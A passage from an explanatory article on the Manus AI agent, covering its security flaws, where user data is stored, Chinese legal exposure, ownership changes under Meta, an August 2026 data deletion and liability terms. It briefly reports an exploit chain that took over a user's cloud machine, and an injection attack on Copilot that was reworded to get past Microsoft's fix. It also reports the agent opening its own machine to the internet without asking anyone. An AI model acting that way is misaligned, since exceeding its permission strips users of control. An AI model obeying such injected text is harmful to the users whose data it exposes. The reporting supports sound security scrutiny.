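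NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux operating system to take full control of the user's cloud machine, including Sentinel and the stored credentials. The researchers did not get into other users' machines or the shared server underneath. Isolation therefore protected other users but not the person whose agent was attacked, and it would probably do about the same at Manus. NebuSec says the Muse team fixed every flaw before publication, but Meta hasn't publicly confirmed this.

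Other agents clearly share the underlying weakness, and other vendors have also given unsatisfying responses to reports. Adversa AI noted that Anthropic rejected one of its reports about coding agents on the grounds that a user who trusts a project folder has agreed to everything configured in it. Rehberger's more specific complaint is that Manus let the agent open its own machine to the internet without asking anyone. Fixing that wouldn't require better models.

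Better models should help somewhat, and Manus benefits from them because it builds on other companies' models. The model Ji named in March 2025 is now several generations old. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against attacks generated by another of its models, and Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to injection than Opus 5, according to The Hacker News. But these attacks can still work on more resistant models. After the researcher Håkon Måløy reported an injection attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, Microsoft blocked his original wording and then moved Copilot to a newer model. Måløy changed the instructions and got the whole attack working again on an even newer model.

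## Where user data goes and who answers for the product

Within days of the launch, Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI and privacy, noted that Manus presented itself as a Chinese company with a team in China but had a legal entity in Singapore. According to Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025), she asked where its servers were, whether it had corporate ties to China, and whether it transferred data there. These questions concern what the company, its owners and governments can do with users' files, which matters even if nobody hijacks the agent.

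### Servers, affiliates and transfers

The company's own documents at first said little about where its servers were. Manus' *Privacy Policy* (2025) took effect on 27 February 2025, a week before the launch, and the company revised it that April. It allowed Butterfly Effect and its partners to store and process personal information "worldwide". It listed the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples but did not mention Singapore or China.

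Amazon later gave a better clue in a press release, *Manus Selects AWS to Power General Purpose AI Agent Serving Millions Globally* (2025), which said that Manus had used AWS, Amazon's cloud service, since the launch. Amazon was publicizing a customer, but it would know whether Manus rented its servers. It wouldn't necessarily know whether Manus also rented servers elsewhere.

Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, says the company stores data in the United States and Singapore. This doesn't quite match Manus' *Data retention policy*, a set of answers for its listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service, which says the company processes and stores all customer data in one AWS region in the eastern United States. Perhaps the Slack answers cover only the Slack app, or one of the statements is out of date. Neither document mentions storage in China.

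Manus can't process data "exclusively" on AWS, because the same listing names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the models it uses, and Google runs Gemini on its own cloud. A résumé sent to Gemini therefore leaves AWS. Manus also says it has "Zero Data Retention" agreements with its model providers, which normally means they don't keep a customer's text after processing it. For the recruiter with a folder of job applications, that promise probably matters more than where the servers are, although customers can't easily check it.

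The 2025 policy listed only one supplier, the analytics company Amplitude, which received records of clicks but not chats. It listed no model providers, although Ji had already confirmed that Manus used Claude and Qwen. The Slack listing is more informative, but like the Transparency Hub it omits Qwen, and it doesn't show whether or when Manus stopped using that model.

The listing also gives a time limit missing from the company's description of the sandbox, which is that Manus keeps customer data for up to 60 days after a contract ends. It keeps support tickets, debugging data and what it calls "customer instance and metadata" indefinitely. Some of this reads like a template, with rules for USB drives and a retention period for logs on the company's premises, although Manus says that all its data is on AWS. The listing also says paying users' sandboxes are kept for 14 days, while the company's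 own site says 21, so the listing's details deserve some caution.

The answer to Jarovsky's question about affiliation was clearly yes in March 2025. The company came from China, its team worked there, and its early backers reportedly included the Chinese investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, according to Fortune (2025). Under the 2025 policy, Butterfly Effect could share users' information with "affiliated companies or group members". The policy also allowed it to disclose information in response to government requests, without limiting which governments.

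The policy neither disclosed transfers to China nor ruled them out. The engineers in Beijing may have been able to read some user data for maintenance, but there is no published evidence that they did. The August 2026 note states where Manus stores user data, but still not which employees can open it or from which countries. This matters because someone in Beijing or Singapore can read a file on a server in Virginia if the company gives them access.

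### The Shenzhen claim and Chinese law

Fox News repeated a more specific claim, that Manus sent users' data to servers in Shenzhen. There seems to be no public evidence for it, such as a record of network traffic or a contract with a data center. AWS's regions in mainland China are in Beijing and Ningxia, so Amazon's account doesn't support the claim. Tencent, an investor, is based in Shenzhen, but that doesn't show where Manus sends its data. The 2025 policy can fairly be criticized for being loose enough to allow such transfers, but that is weak evidence that they happened.

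The legal argument about Chinese ties is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the servers being in Shenzhen. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. If anyone Beijing can compel is able to read Manus users' files, Beijing could demand those files wherever they are stored, and a privacy policy wouldn't prevent it.

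How much this should worry users depends mostly on who can access their data. Chinese authorities would find it harder to compel a Singapore company with no staff, owners or affiliates in China, though its founders could still face pressure if they travel to China or have relatives there. Strict internal controls would also help by limiting which files employees can open and hand over.

The company doesn't appear to have answered the argument about the intelligence law directly. It has instead relied on having its headquarters in Singapore and storing data outside China. Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) describes these as steps a Chinese AI firm has to take if it wants American customers or investors, along with declining money from state-owned funds and blocking data transfers back to Chinese servers. Outsiders can't confirm that transfers are blocked as easily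 as they can confirm that a headquarters has moved.

Alabama and Tennessee reportedly barred Manus from government devices. It is unclear whether either state had evidence about Manus in particular or was acting on a general concern about Chinese technology. A state can reasonably ban a product from devices that hold residents' records without proof of a leak, so the bans are weak evidence of what Manus did with data.

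### Changes of owner

Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, invested in Butterfly Effect in April 2025, and the US Treasury reportedly reviewed the investment under rules that restrict American funding of Chinese AI. Sacra, which profiles private companies, puts Butterfly Effect's funding as of 2025 at $85 million. There is no sign that Benchmark's investment changed where customers' data went or who could read it, though having an American investor made the company look less Chinese to them.

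The move of the company's headquarters to Singapore later that year probably mattered more. The company also cut most of its team in China, which should have reduced the number of people there with access to its systems, though perhaps not to zero. When Meta bought the company that December, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune that Manus would discontinue its services and operations in China, which suggests that it still had some there.

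The spokesperson also said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" after the purchase. That addressed one of Jarovsky's concerns, but Meta's ownership worried some customers because Meta makes most of its money from advertising based on personal data. Under the 2025 policy, users' information could pass to a buyer as an asset. Manus had also promised in the policy not to sell or share that information with third parties for targeted advertising, but Meta, as the parent company, was arguably no longer a third party.

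Seth Dobrin, the chief executive of Arya Labs, called Manus his favorite AI platform but stopped using it because of its sale to Meta. He objected to Meta's data practices in general and to "how they essentially weaponize people's personal data against them", but didn't allege that Meta had misused anyone's Manus files. Telecom Live's *Sorry Mark Zuckerberg, customers of the company with Chinese roots* relays the remark from a CNBC report and mentions other departing customers, but doesn't give a number.

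One data flow under Meta is well documented. According to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*, people who joined Manus with a Facebook account had information from Meta's Accounts Center shared with Manus to personalize the service, and they could disconnect the two at any time. It is much less clear how much data went from Manus to Meta, for example whether Meta's staff or advertising systems could use the contents of a Manus task.

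In April 2026, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The order came from China's cabinet-level economic planning body, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Officials had already restricted the travel of Manus executives and begun checking whether the sale complied with technology export laws, according to *China Intervenes in Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database.

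China claimed a say over Manus, a company based in Singapore, because its original research and core code came from a team in Beijing, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The Chinese state saw their transfer to Meta as the loss of a strategic technology.

Beijing's block of the sale shows that it has real leverage over the people who run Manus, which makes the concern about the intelligence law more plausible than it would be for a company with no such history. The block doesn't prove that Beijing can read users' files, because a government can stop a sale through export law and by keeping executives in the country, without any access to the company's servers. There is still no public evidence that Beijing asked Manus's leaders for user data or received any from them.

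Meta began separating its systems from Manus's at the start of June. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems. Sacra adds that the companies stopped sharing data and that Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for work. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*, citing Bloomberg, says that Meta had shared tools and data with Manus after announcing the deal. The reported measures mainly protected Meta's information, and customers heard two months later what would happen to their data.

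According to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), the founders were by then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. Sacra reports that some of the early Chinese backers also took part in a buyback bid. If those backers became owners again, Meta's assurance about Chinese ownership no longer holds. When Manus resumed independent operations in September, it said that the founding team would continue to lead the company but did not list its shareholders. It is unclear who owns how much of Manus now, or what the funding round reported in October changed, so Jarovsky's question about affiliation is open again.

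### The August 2026 deletion

On 11 August, Manus told users that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired Manus. The deletion would begin at 8 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August. Affected users could download a backup before then and restore it from 25 August, but they would have no access to their accounts for the two days in between.

Manus sent reminders by email and in the app, but people who had signed up with an Apple ID or a Facebook account got only the in-app notice, because Manus didn't have their email addresses. Someone in that group who didn't open Manus for two weeks in August could have lost months of work without seeing a reminder.

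According to Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026), if an affected account was older than the acquisition and its details hadn't changed since, Manus deleted only its connector authorizations and any tasks created or updated after the acquisition. If the user had opened the account or changed its email address since then, Manus deleted the whole account. That user needed separate backups of the account and its tasks, and couldn't restore the tasks without the account backup.

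Only a team's owner could back up the team's work. If an affected owner had changed their email address in February, Manus would delete the entire team account, including the files of colleagues who had been there since 2025. Those colleagues could do little except ask the owner to make the backup in time.

The company handled the practical side fairly well. It gave partial refunds for subscriptions it canceled, kept the service free for those users until the deletion began, and set no deadline for restoring a backup. It also warned that the backup files were the only way to recover the data, which implies that it would keep no restorable copy. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* confirmed during the deletion period that affected users had no access.

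Manus gave much less detail about the reasons for the deletion. It cited the separation from Meta and "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", and said there had been no security incident. It didn't name the jurisdictions or the rules, and the help page refers repeatedly to "affected regions" without listing any. 凤凰网's *重磅！Manus官宣脱离Meta独立，真能重回原样吗？* (2026) pointed out that Manus was still unavailable in mainland China, so the deletion mainly affected people elsewhere. The notice gives its deadlines in US Eastern and Central European time as well as Singapore time, but companies with customers around the world often do that.

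Manus hasn't confirmed any explanation for the deletion. Beijing may have ordered it as part of undoing the sale, which would fit the cutoff date. But an order to erase everything from the Meta period would presumably have covered all users, and this deletion covered only some regions. Local privacy law is another possible reason. The aim can't have been to keep the information away from Manus for good, since users could upload the same files again two days later. Regulators may have objected to a direct transfer from a Meta subsidiary to a newly independent company, which a fresh upload by each user would avoid.

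The notice also gives no information about whether Meta ever held copies of users' tasks or, if so, whether Meta deleted them too. For customers like Dobrin, that would have been the most important thing to know.

### Who pays when the agent makes a mistake

If the recruiter's agent emails one applicant's salary history to another, buys a year's subscription instead of a month's, or deletes the wrong folder, the user bears nearly all the loss under Manus' *Platform Service Terms* (2025), which took effect on 27 February 2025. The company may have since replaced these terms, because its help page *Will my personal data be deleted after I delete my account?* now refers to "Terms of Use". The 2025 terms still show how Manus divided responsibility at launch.

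The 2025 terms make users "fully responsible for monitoring and approving the use of AI-generated output" and for any actions based on it. This fits an agent badly, because the agent may send an email before the user reads anything, perhaps while their computer is off. It makes sense for a chatbot, whose user can read an answer before acting on it.

If the company is liable at all, the terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous three months. The limit would be $57 for a customer on a $19-a-month plan, the cheapest that Sacra lists, and zero for a free user. The terms also exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and offer only "reasonable efforts" to help recover damaged files.

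The applicant whose salary history leaked never agreed to these terms and could still bring a claim. If the claim is against Butterfly Effect, the terms require the recruiter to cover the company's damages and legal fees. They also make the recruiter responsible for having permission to upload applicants' personal data. The company places both obligations on the recruiter even though its own demonstration showed Manus being used for hiring.

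The terms also forbid reverse engineering and unauthorized security testing, which seems to cover much of what Jian and Rehberger did. The company doesn't appear to have acted against either of them. Enforcing that rule would have made users less safe, since Rehberger reported his findings privately first.

The law of the user's country or region governs the terms, so liability varies from place to place. The terms preserve consumers' legal rights and don't exclude the company's liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by its negligence, where the law forbids such exclusions.

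In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The recruiter would therefore probably owe the seller for the year's subscription, unless the seller's refund policy or another law helps. A business that uses Manus to run a customer-service bot can expect similar treatment. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

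European consumers may soon be in a stronger position, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Someone whose family photographs the agent deleted might have a claim if they could show that the software was defective, but the recruiter's work files wouldn't qualify.

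Responsibility is hardest to settle when someone hijacks the agent, because the attacker is to blame but the victim may never find out who that was. The 2025 terms make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, and the liability cap applies even if the company was negligent. A court might be less willing to enforce the cap if the company knew about the flaw and didn't fix it. Rehberger's report of June 2025 could matter then, because it shows when the company learned of the planted-document attack.

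Xiao Hong doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about users' privacy or about who should pay for the agent's mistakes. He came closest when Manus was sold to Meta, saying the company could build on a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made" (eWeek, *Meta Makes $2 Billion Bet on AI Agents With Manus Acquisition*). That reassured customers about the product but didn't tell them what Meta could do with their data. He later suggested that an agent could perhaps count as a person, but didn't say who would pay its debts.
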